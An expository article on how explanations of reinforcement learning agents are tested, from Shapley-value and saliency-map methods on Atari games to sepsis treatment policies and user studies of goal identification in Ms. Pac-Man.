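# How explanations from reinforcement learning agents are validated in medicine and finance

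## What a policy is, and what an explanation of it claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Its best-known successes came in games such as Go and StarCraft II, but researchers also train agents to recommend drug doses in intensive care and to set the weights of investment portfolios. Most of these agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and the numbers in the network don't show why the agent made a decision. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers in the field and finds no consensus even on how to classify them.

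A wrong explanation matters more in medicine and finance than in a game, because a doctor or portfolio manager has to act on the agent's advice and answer for the result. Somebody therefore has to check the explanation as well as the agent. One can compare the explanation with how the agent works, with expert opinion, or with what people do after reading it. An explanation that passes one of these checks may fail the others, and the reasons begin with what the agent has learned.

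### A patient as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often collapses. Every four hours, doctors treating a patient with sepsis in intensive care decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. The state is what they know at that moment, including blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and earlier doses, and each measurement is a feature of the state. The action is the pair of doses they choose. Four hours later the patient is in a new state, partly because of the treatment and partly by chance. The designer of the agent adds a reward, a number that follows each action. It might be 100 if the patient leaves hospital alive, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 at every step before that. The AI Clinician, a well-known agent for sepsis, follows this scheme. Choosing portfolio weights fits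 it too. The state holds recent prices and current holdings, the action is the new set of weights, and the reward is the gain or loss over the next period, often minus trading costs.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To choose well, the agent has to look past the next four hours, since a large dose of fluid may lift the pressure now and flood the lungs tomorrow. It therefore aims at the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting a little less:

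$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that follows the twelfth decision, two days from now, counts as about 89.5 today. The action value, or Q value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that has a Q value for every action can take the action with the highest one.

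In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent starts with guesses at these values and corrects them one step at a time. Suppose it rates a certain dose at 60, the next four hours bring no reward, and the best action in the state that follows is rated 80. That experience suggests the dose was worth 0.99 × 80 = 79.2, so the agent moves its guess part of the way there, say a tenth, to 61.9. Real problems have far too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates them instead, and nobody can look up why it scored one dose higher than another.

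Nobody would let an agent learn by trial and error on real patients, so it learns from a fixed set of records. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives health care as a typical case of this arrangement. For the same reason, the designers don't test the finished policy on patients to find out whether it is any good. They use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well the policy would do from records of decisions that other people made. In its simplest form, the method reweights the records. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 per cent of the patients in some state, and the new policy would give one to all of them. Each recorded patient who got the drug then counts five times, and the rest are dropped. The weights multiply from step to step, so three such decisions in a row produce a weight of 125, and the estimate can end up depending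 on only a few patients.

Even a sound estimate of how well a policy would perform doesn't measure the quality of its explanation. The calculation uses only the recorded states, actions and rewards, the doctors' usual choices and the policy's own choices. A hospital could replace a careful explanation with a random list of measurements and the estimate would not change. A good explanation doesn't imply a good policy either, since it can accurately describe why a dangerous policy acts as it does. The estimate also assumes that someone carries out every recommendation. In practice, doctors carry out some and refuse others, and an explanation could make a difference to the patient by influencing which ones they follow.

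### What the explanation is about

A doctor who asks why an agent recommended a vasopressor probably wants to know why it chose the drug over more fluid. But the doctor could also be asking why the agent assigns the drug such a high value, which facts about this patient make the treatment turn out better or worse, or which past patients led the agent to learn this. These questions are about the chosen action, its value, the outcome of following the policy, and the training, respectively, and a statement that is true of one can be false of another.

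*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) puts explanations of an agent's training in their own category. It describes a method that Gottesman and colleagues published in 2020 for finding the recorded steps whose removal would change the agent's Q values most. If the advice for today's patient depends on three old records, a doctor can check those records for errors. This helps with auditing the data, but it does not identify which of today's measurements led to today's dose.

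Milani and colleagues also describe a way to explain the value in terms of goals. Before training, the designers split the reward into named parts, such as survival and harm from the drug, and the Q value then splits into the same parts. A user can see that an action scores well on survival and badly on harm. Most explanations in medicine and finance instead give each input measurement a number for its contribution to some output. This is called feature attribution, and it is usually post hoc, meaning that someone computes it after training for a policy that nobody can read directly.

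### Dividing a number among the inputs

The usual tool comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let F be the set of players, and let v(C) be what a group C achieves on its own. Lloyd Shapley's formula of 1953 gives player i the share

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what player i adds by joining the group C. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore player i's average contribution over all possible joining orders.

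In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. No party can win alone and any two can win together, so whichever party joins second creates the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even though C has only two seats. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total change, players who always make the same difference get the same share, players who never make a difference get nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sums of the shares in each game.

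To explain a model, one treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. This requires defining v(C), the output when only the features in C are known. A network that expects thirty measurements can't produce an output from only twelve, so somebody must decide how to treat the other eighteen as unknown. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes v(C) to be the model's average output over cases that share the known values, and calls the result SHAP. Exact averages are hard to compute, so the paper's practical versions may assume that the features vary independently and fill the gaps with values from other cases. Under that assumption, a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average.

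*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which explains a model's output for a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by removing some of its features, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model with only a few terms, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation, and they need to hold only near that case. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the original model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

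Integrated gradients needs a baseline input x′, a neutral starting point such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and add up, along the way, how steeply the output F responds to each feature:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

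The contributions sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

These methods can disagree even on simple functions. One example, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because the larger input never limits the output along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since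 found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they establish new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Any proof of uniqueness in this area depends on conditions and a reference point that somebody chose.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues use the same Shapley formula to explain an agent's behaviour, predictions and outcomes, but change what v(C) measures. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability that the policy takes a given action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match the known features. For predictions, it is the estimated future reward, averaged over the same states. For outcomes, it is the total reward the agent would earn if it had to act on partial information in this one state but had full information everywhere else.

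The running example is a car that follows road signs. Each sign shows an arrow and a distance, and the car turns the way the arrow points. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles", and the left and right routes to the goal are equally long. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles", and a right turn would take the car off the map. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. The Shapley values are as follows.

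| Junction | What the numbers explain | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | Probability of turning right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right, 10 miles | Total reward earned | 0 | 0 |
| Right, 10 miles | Total reward predicted | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Probability of turning left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Total reward earned | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Left, 2 miles | Total reward predicted | 0.25 | 0.25 |

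At the first junction, the sign determines what the car does but doesn't affect how well the trip goes. It also lowers the forecast, because a car at this sign is further from home than a car at the other one. A reader who saw only one unlabelled pair of numbers could draw any of three incompatible conclusions about the sign.

The distance column shows half the credit for the turn, even though the car ignores distance. On this route each distance occurs with only one arrow, so anyone who knows the distance can infer the turn, and averaging over matching states gives credit for that information. Filling in unknown features independently avoids this and always gives an unused feature zero, but the policy must then respond to combinations that never occur, such as a left arrow at ten miles. Beechey and colleagues have good reasons to prefer averages over real states, partly because neural networks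 tend to use every input a little and partly because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. But in a patient most measurements move together, so a doctor who sees credit next to lactate cannot tell whether the policy uses lactate or something that rises with it.

A more common mistake is to explain the wrong quantity. Several published studies apply SHAP to an agent's value function, its estimate of future reward. Beechey and colleagues point out that the resulting numbers explain the agent's forecast, not its behaviour. Their clearest example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, where a perfect agent always draws. When the agent must block a line or lose, the outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, as any player would. The prediction explanation gives every square zero because the expected result is a draw from every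 position.

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for any policy, each feature's signed contributions to behaviour average exactly zero over all the states the agent visits, as do its contributions to predictions. A chart of "average importance" across many patients must therefore use another kind of average, such as the mean absolute contribution, and its caption should state which.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is practical only for small problems, because the calculation runs through every subset of the features and, for each subset, through the states. Beechey and colleagues describe a four-by-four Minesweeper board, with 16 features and roughly 175,000 states, as close to the feasible limit. Forty clinical measurements would have more than a trillion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train additional neural networks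 to estimate the values, and they prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the best possible solution. Real training isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions, so a user would see one network's estimate of what drives another, with its own errors.

### Lactate, blood pressure and the choice of drug

An invented example brings the problem back to the bedside. Let x₁ be 1 if the patient's lactate is high (lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and 0 if it is normal. Let x₂ be 1 if blood pressure is low and 0 if it is normal. The agent has two actions, with these values:

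Q(fluids) = 10 + 4x₁ + x₂

Q(vasopressor) = 9 + 4x₁ + 3x₂

| Patient | Q(fluids) | Q(vasopressor) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal (0, 0) | 10 | 9 | Fluids |
| High lactate only (1, 0) | 14 | 13 | Fluids |
| Low pressure only (0, 1) | 11 | 12 | Vasopressor |
| Both abnormal (1, 1) | 15 | 16 | Vasopressor |

When a patient deteriorates from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the advice switches from fluids to vasopressor, and the vasopressor's value rises from 9 to 16. With (0, 0) as the reference, Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models attributes 4 of the 7-point rise to lactate and 3 to blood pressure. Integrated gradients gives the same figures because the slopes are constant. An accurate display would therefore show these figures.

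The change of choice depends on the difference between the two drugs' values, Q(vasopressor) − Q(fluids) = −1 + 2x₂. Lactate cancels out of this difference because high lactate raises the value of both drugs equally. The difference goes from −1 to +1, and blood pressure accounts for the whole change of 2. The table confirms that changing blood pressure alone always alters the advice, while changing lactate alone never does.

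A doctor who read "lactate 4, blood pressure 3" as the reason for the vasopressor would expect the advice to change once lactate returned to normal, but it would not. The figures correctly account for the drug's value, but not for the choice to give it. Neither a neural network nor a poor approximation causes this mismatch, because every number involved is a sum of simple terms.

The choice of averages matters here too. Suppose that on some ward lactate and blood pressure are always either both normal or both abnormal, so that half the patients are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). If we average over real patients, as Beechey and colleagues do, lactate and blood pressure each get 0.25 for the probability of a vasopressor, just as in the case of the car's right turn. Lactate does let an observer on this ward guess the advice, even though it has no effect on which drug the policy chooses.

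### Faithful, plausible, useful, and properly relied on

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what drives the policy's choice. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide it into soundness, which means that the explanation is true to the model, and completeness, which means that it contains enough to compute the output from the input. The figures 4 and 3 are sound as an account of the vasopressor's value. They are badly incomplete as an account of the advice, because nobody can work out the choice without the matching figures for fluids. (Surrogate fidelity, the share of decisions on which a simpler stand-in model agrees with the policy, is a measure of agreement and should not pass for faithfulness.)

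The most direct test of an explanation uses a model whose workings are already understood. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten words per review, so the true reasons were known in advance, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. For policies that nobody can read, Cheng and colleagues report that researchers commonly remove the features the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted such tests because an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output may drop for that reason rather than because an important feature was removed. Removal tests can also disagree with each other. For the patient with both problems in the two-drug example, setting lactate back to normal lowers the vasopressor's value from 16 to 12, while correcting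 blood pressure lowers it only to 13. Lactate would therefore pass as the leading reason in a removal test on values but fail in one on choices.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person or matches expert opinion. It is easy to measure by asking people, but it is also easily mistaken for faithfulness. Milani and colleagues warn that explanations people write in ordinary language to rationalise what an agent did may raise trust without any basis in how the agent decides.

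An explanation is useful if it measurably improves what people do or predict. In a well-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations were useful because they showed that the model relied on snow, which has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf. However, the same students answered before and after, and no separate group took a second look without explanations. Because the model was bad by design, any loss of trust also counted as success, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people keep their trust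 in a good model.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is good and rejecting it when it is bad. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 80 of them are sound. A doctor who accepts all 100 follows the 20 unsound ones too. If a new display raises the number accepted from 70 to 90, at least ten of those 90 must be unsound, and we can't tell from the increase alone whether patients benefited. Evaluators have to count the sound and unsound recommendations that doctors accept separately.

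Any of the four can occur without the rest. For example, a sepsis agent might come to depend on a ward code because the sickest patients were in one ward when the hospital collected its records. If the ward code is input 31, a display that reads "input 31: +0.8" is faithful. But no doctor knows what input 31 is or would consider it a medical reason, the display doesn't improve anyone's decisions or predictions, and the staff still accept all the agent's advice. A display that reads "high lactate and low blood pressure" would be plausible but false, and the staff would accept unsound advice as readily as before.

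Staff might next learn that the agent tends to recommend vasopressors at night. The time of day is not one of its inputs, and no doctor would consider it a reason to give the drug. But if the ward admits most of its patients at night, the tip will measurably improve the staff's predictions of the agent's next recommendation. The tip is therefore useful, even though it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

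Appropriate reliance can occur without the other three, for example in a team of senior doctors who examine every patient themselves. They may accept the sound recommendations and refuse the unsound ones whatever explanation they are shown. If that explanation were a random list of measurements, their reliance would still be appropriate, even though the list would be false, look odd to them and change nothing they do. Researchers who observed only doctors shown the list could easily credit it for their appropriate reliance. To see that the list had no effect, they would need a second group that received the same advice without an explanation.

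## Atari agents: testing saliency maps by changing the game

One way to test whether an explanation identifies what drives a policy is to change that thing and see whether the agent acts differently. Researchers can do this easily in a video game, but not with a patient or yesterday's market. Saulières notes that most experiments on the explanations in this section used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

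An Atari agent's state is the picture on the screen, so its features are pixels. A saliency map shows feature attributions as a heat map over the screen, brightest where the agent's output depends most on the pixels.

### Three ways to make the map

The gradient version measures how steeply the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it for an agent that takes the action with the highest Q value. Near the current screen s₀, the Q value is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the map:

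$$Q(s,a)\approx w^{\top}s+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

People find these maps hard to read, so Iyer and colleagues also propose a map that shows the effect of each whole object. A program finds each object on the screen, paints over it in the background colour, and subtracts the new Q value from the old one. A positive difference marks an object that raises the agent's expected reward, such as a cherry in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative difference marks a threat.

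Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced the blurring version in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The agents' networks have an actor output that scores each possible action and a critic output that estimates future reward. The researchers blur a small patch of the screen and run the network again. The patch's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores. Repeating this every five pixels produces the actor's map, and doing the same with the reward estimate produces the critic's.

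Squaring and adding the changes in the action scores can make a patch look important even when blurring it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent scores left, stay and right at 2, 1 and 0. Blurring one patch lowers left to 0.5, so stay now scores highest, and the patch gets ½ × 1.5² = 1.125. Blurring a second patch instead raises all three scores by 1. The agent's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so its behaviour doesn't change, yet this patch gets ½ × 3 = 1.5 and looks brighter than the first. Lactate had the same effect in the two-drug example. Object maps share this weakness because they measure the value of one action without comparing it with the others.

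### From bright patches to claims about strategy

Researchers usually use saliency maps to argue for a claim about what the agent is doing. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks in a row. Greydanus and colleagues saw the tunnel's location light up on the critic's map within one frame and stay lit until the tunnel was complete, and they wrote that the agent enters a "tunneling mode". In Pong, their map showed little besides the agent's paddle as the ball approached. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats one predictable opponent.

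The researchers tested the method once against a known answer. They trained some agents on screens with a few extra pixels at the top that encoded an expert's chosen move, and trained control agents on screens where those pixels were random. The two groups played similarly, but their saliency maps were clearly different in all three games. This shows that blurring can reveal a planted cue in a fixed place, but it falls far short of showing that an agent aims, tracks a target or has a plan.

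In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how often anyone had checked such claims. They searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 equated bright areas with the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence.

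For one of the three, researchers ran a submarine game several more times and confirmed that the agent mostly died of suffocation, as its apparent neglect of the oxygen meter had suggested. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara, who changed what was on the screen. They put an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned in training. The agent did not eat it, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised its route. When they inverted a formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

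Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper describes an agent as having noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. The count of 46 depends heavily on a single paper by Yang and colleagues, which contributed 17 of the claims. But none of those 17, and none of the eight from Greydanus and colleagues, came with an experiment.

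### Turning a claim into an experiment

Atrey and colleagues first rewrite a claim so that it can be shown to be false. In the new version, they specify what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. For the tunnel, the claim is roughly that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

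The researchers then change the game state using ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games with adjustable settings for the score, the enemies and the position of every brick. When they alter a setting, the game draws the new screen itself. The change should leave the relevant idea intact. For example, moving the whole wall sideways preserves a tunnel through it. Moving the player to a random spot changes many things at once, which would make the result hard to interpret.

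Finally, they make new maps and measure the average saliency in a box around the object. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels in general, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. They run this test with gradient, blur and object maps.

In Breakout, saliency on the tunnel through the bricks weakened when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear. Mirroring the screen gave the same result. They conclude that the original saliency depended on location, and that the agent doesn't aim at tunnels in general.

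The evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because this experiment measured saliency and did not record where the agent sent the ball. The agent might still aim at the tunnel it usually digs, without having learned that a tunnel elsewhere would work as well. Even that would undermine the usual reading of the map, because "aims at tunnels" suggests a skill that transfers to tunnels in other places.

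In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player has to travel every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so perhaps the agent was using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or counting it down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of each change over the first 1,000 steps.

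The agent's total reward changed under all four interventions, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map therefore correctly marked the score as important, but it gave almost no indication of when a false score would ruin the agent's play. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows three of the four as significant. Even the highest correlation for any type of map, 0.29, would account for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

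In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot danger at close range. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 recorded frames. However, their appendix shows that all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the blur maps when nearer the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, those correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and the correlations on the object maps were even closer to zero. The weak pattern in the recordings mostly disappeared when the researchers controlled the distance, which supports the use of experiments more strongly than finding no pattern in the recordings would have.

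### Inputs the network never met

Researchers change the bricks in the game's underlying state and let the game redraw them because smearing a patch of the screen would create an image that no sequence of joystick moves can produce. Training corrected the network's responses only to real screens, so its response to a smeared one is arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted removal tests for this reason.

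Greydanus and colleagues knew of the problem. They chose blurring because gradients can point towards pictures the game could never show, and because covering part of the image with a grey square adds new edges and colours. They describe a blurred ball as a ball whose position is uncertain. People naturally read a blur that way, but the network was not trained to treat it as uncertainty.

Changing the state reduces this risk but does not remove it. No normal game of Amidar starts with a score of 3,000 that then counts down. The agent may have died early because it relied on the score, or because the digits were unlike any it had seen at that point in a game.

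The same difficulty arises with hospital records and market prices. If someone raises a patient's lactate from 1 to 8 but leaves blood acidity, heart rate and blood pressure at healthy values, the result resembles few if any patients in the records, so the policy's output may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Altered prices can be impossible by definition. If a share closed near its high for the day and someone raises only the closing price by 5 per cent, the closing price is now above the day's high.

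*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which concerns text rather than treatment, counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone alters the input. As a safeguard, the alterations must be of a kind that the model was trained on. A designer could meet this second condition by hiding some measurements at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them.

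Researchers can instead change correlated measurements together. This keeps the patient realistic, but if lactate and blood pressure always change together, the test can't separate their effects. A simulator, like the one that exists for bricks in Breakout, avoids this problem by letting the researcher change a cause and then computing everything that follows from it.

### How far the Atari result reaches

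Three misleading maps are enough to show that a saliency map alone can't establish a claim about an agent's strategy, but not how often such claims are wrong. Atrey and colleagues picked their hypotheses by watching for behaviour that was popular, unusual or interesting, and they used two games and one kind of agent, trained with default settings. They call the choice of agent arbitrary because they were studying the method of testing.

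That agent had no memory beyond the frames in its input, while the agents of Greydanus and colleagues did. The Breakout experiment therefore tested the general idea of tunnel-aiming on a different agent from the one said to have a tunneling mode. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes to the game would not work well on agents with memory, which may remember earlier changes.

The method also depends on a simulator that the researcher can control. A researcher could make some of the Breakout changes by editing pixels, with more work, but the Amidar game has to run for anyone to see whether the agent dies. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that people still have to look at the maps both to form the hypotheses and to verify them. This objection is fair for the choice of hypotheses and for much of the Breakout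 case, but less so for Amidar, where the conclusion is based on measured correlations.

### Later tests in games and route planning

Huber and colleagues wanted a test that a computer could run without anyone inspecting the maps. They compared five methods on four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned. Most methods passed, but the original blur map depended little on the output layer, which most directly determines the decision. When they changed the formula to count changes only for the chosen action, instead of adding them up across all actions, the map depended much more on that layer.

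In their other test, they fully obscured the screen and uncovered it a little at a time, beginning with the regions that were brightest on the saliency map. With a good map, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. Methods that hid pixels with black did best when the test also used black, and did poorly when it used random noise. In one version, which used random noise and a score for the chosen action, randomly generated maps beat all the tuned methods on two of the four games. Changing how two of the methods hid pixels improved their results in that version, but their results on black screens then fell to about the level of random maps.

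The best method also depended on the quantity being explained. SARFA did best at showing what favoured the chosen action over others, while blacking out patches of the screen did best at showing what affected the value of the state. In the maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never marked the on-screen score as relevant, while every other method regularly did. The score indicates how well the game is going but is little help in choosing a move, so a reader who sees it highlighted on a map of state value could easily mistake it for a reason behind the agent's move.

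Explanation methods can get similar test scores and still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports deletion tests on policies that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop that the explanation ranked highest changed the decision in about half of all steps. Three attribution methods scored almost equally well but disagreed about which family of features mattered. For one design, altering the top-ranked stop changed 47 per cent of decisions after training, but it also changed 27 per cent when the network had random weights, so a changed decision alone is weak evidence for an explanation. Measures of faithfulness can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes established measures that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

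*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) returns to editing the state. Its benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and one of its tools changes the game state and records what the agent then does. However, the final score is how accurately a language model predicts the agent's action in a new state when given the explanation. This score is labelled faithfulness, but it is closer to a measure of usefulness, since the tip about vasopressors at night could also score well.

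Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the console so that every step from joystick to screen is known and gradient methods can run through it. Their versions match a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can therefore test explanation methods on a complex machine whose workings are known, though this does not reveal the workings of an agent's network playing on it. They demonstrate gradients on the path from the joystick to the screen, and consider the gap that Atrey and colleagues exposed still open.

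### The same idea on hospital data

Two studies from 2026 apply related tests to sepsis policies. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) uses a simulation of sepsis care built from about 17,000 patient records. He removes one input at a time and measures how the policy's behaviour changes. His policy achieved the highest possible survival probability in the simulation, yet it relied mainly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's changing condition. The policy's inputs are averages over groups of similar patients. Removing the dosing history produces an input that is not one of those averages, so the warning about unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

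Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, use real records from a Boston hospital to compare two policies, only one of which takes earlier doses as an input. For each patient, they set lactate to 15 levels in turn, from well below average to far above it, and keep everything else as recorded. Treatment guidelines suggest that treatment should increase as lactate rises. The policy without earlier doses increased treatment by about 10 per cent. The policy with earlier doses reduced it by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate levels, although it had scored slightly better in off-policy evaluation.

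Ren and Liao suggest that it had copied doctors who withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care, since lactate is often very high by then. That is plausible, but the two policies also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison can't show that the earlier doses alone caused the fault. The test also pairs extreme lactate with the blood pressure and doses of a patient whose lactate was never that high. Ren and Liao list the assumption that these values can change independently among their limitations.

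In a more realistic test, they lower blood pressure alone, and then lower it while raising heart rate and lactate, as would happen in a patient going into shock. The policy without earlier doses raised the vasopressor more steeply in the second case. The other policy responded almost identically in both cases, and on a newer set of records from the same hospital it gave the sicker patients less vasopressor. These tests check a policy against medical guidelines, but the same procedure could check an explanation against a policy. If a chart for the faulty policy showed high lactate raising the dose, the lactate test would contradict it.

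## Game agents: asking people to name the agent's goal

An explanation can identify exactly what drives a policy without helping the reader understand it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they do, and most don't. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238, just under a quarter in each case. Milani and colleagues add that some of the user studies in their survey asked whether people believed the explanations were useful, without checking whether they were.

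### Opinions and actions

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on participants' ratings, typically of their satisfaction, confidence or understanding on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings may change with the wording of the question or the mix of participants. They also argue that researchers often claim success from good ratings without testing the explanation with its intended users and for its intended purpose.

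They recommend tasks with answers that researchers can check. In the most common one, participants predict the agent's next action. This is easy to score, but people may guess correctly, and the explanation can't mention the action without giving the answer away. The task is also awkward when there are very many possible actions, as with portfolio weights. Because an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, predicting one of them shows little about whether a person understands that goal.

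Researchers can instead ask people to name an agent's goal. They train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, show an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and ask which goal that agent is pursuing. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the reward.

Another task is to ask people what would have to change for the agent to act differently. This question would expose the misleading display in the two-drug example, because readers would probably name lactate. Researchers can score how well people find faults in the same way, if they plant the fault themselves. Gyevnar and Towers discuss finding faults as a reason to explain agents but don't list it as a separate measure.

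### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to name the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. In this game, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating an energy pill.

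The researchers trained one agent to eat dots and another to eat energy pills and ghosts. A third earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive, and a fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants chose which of the four goals that agent had. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

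Every participant saw four kinds of explanation, in random order, and answered four questions about each:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the next action, made with SARFA.

The table shows the results. An answer counts as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident". The last column gives the average rating for how well the explanation helped people understand the goal.

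| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

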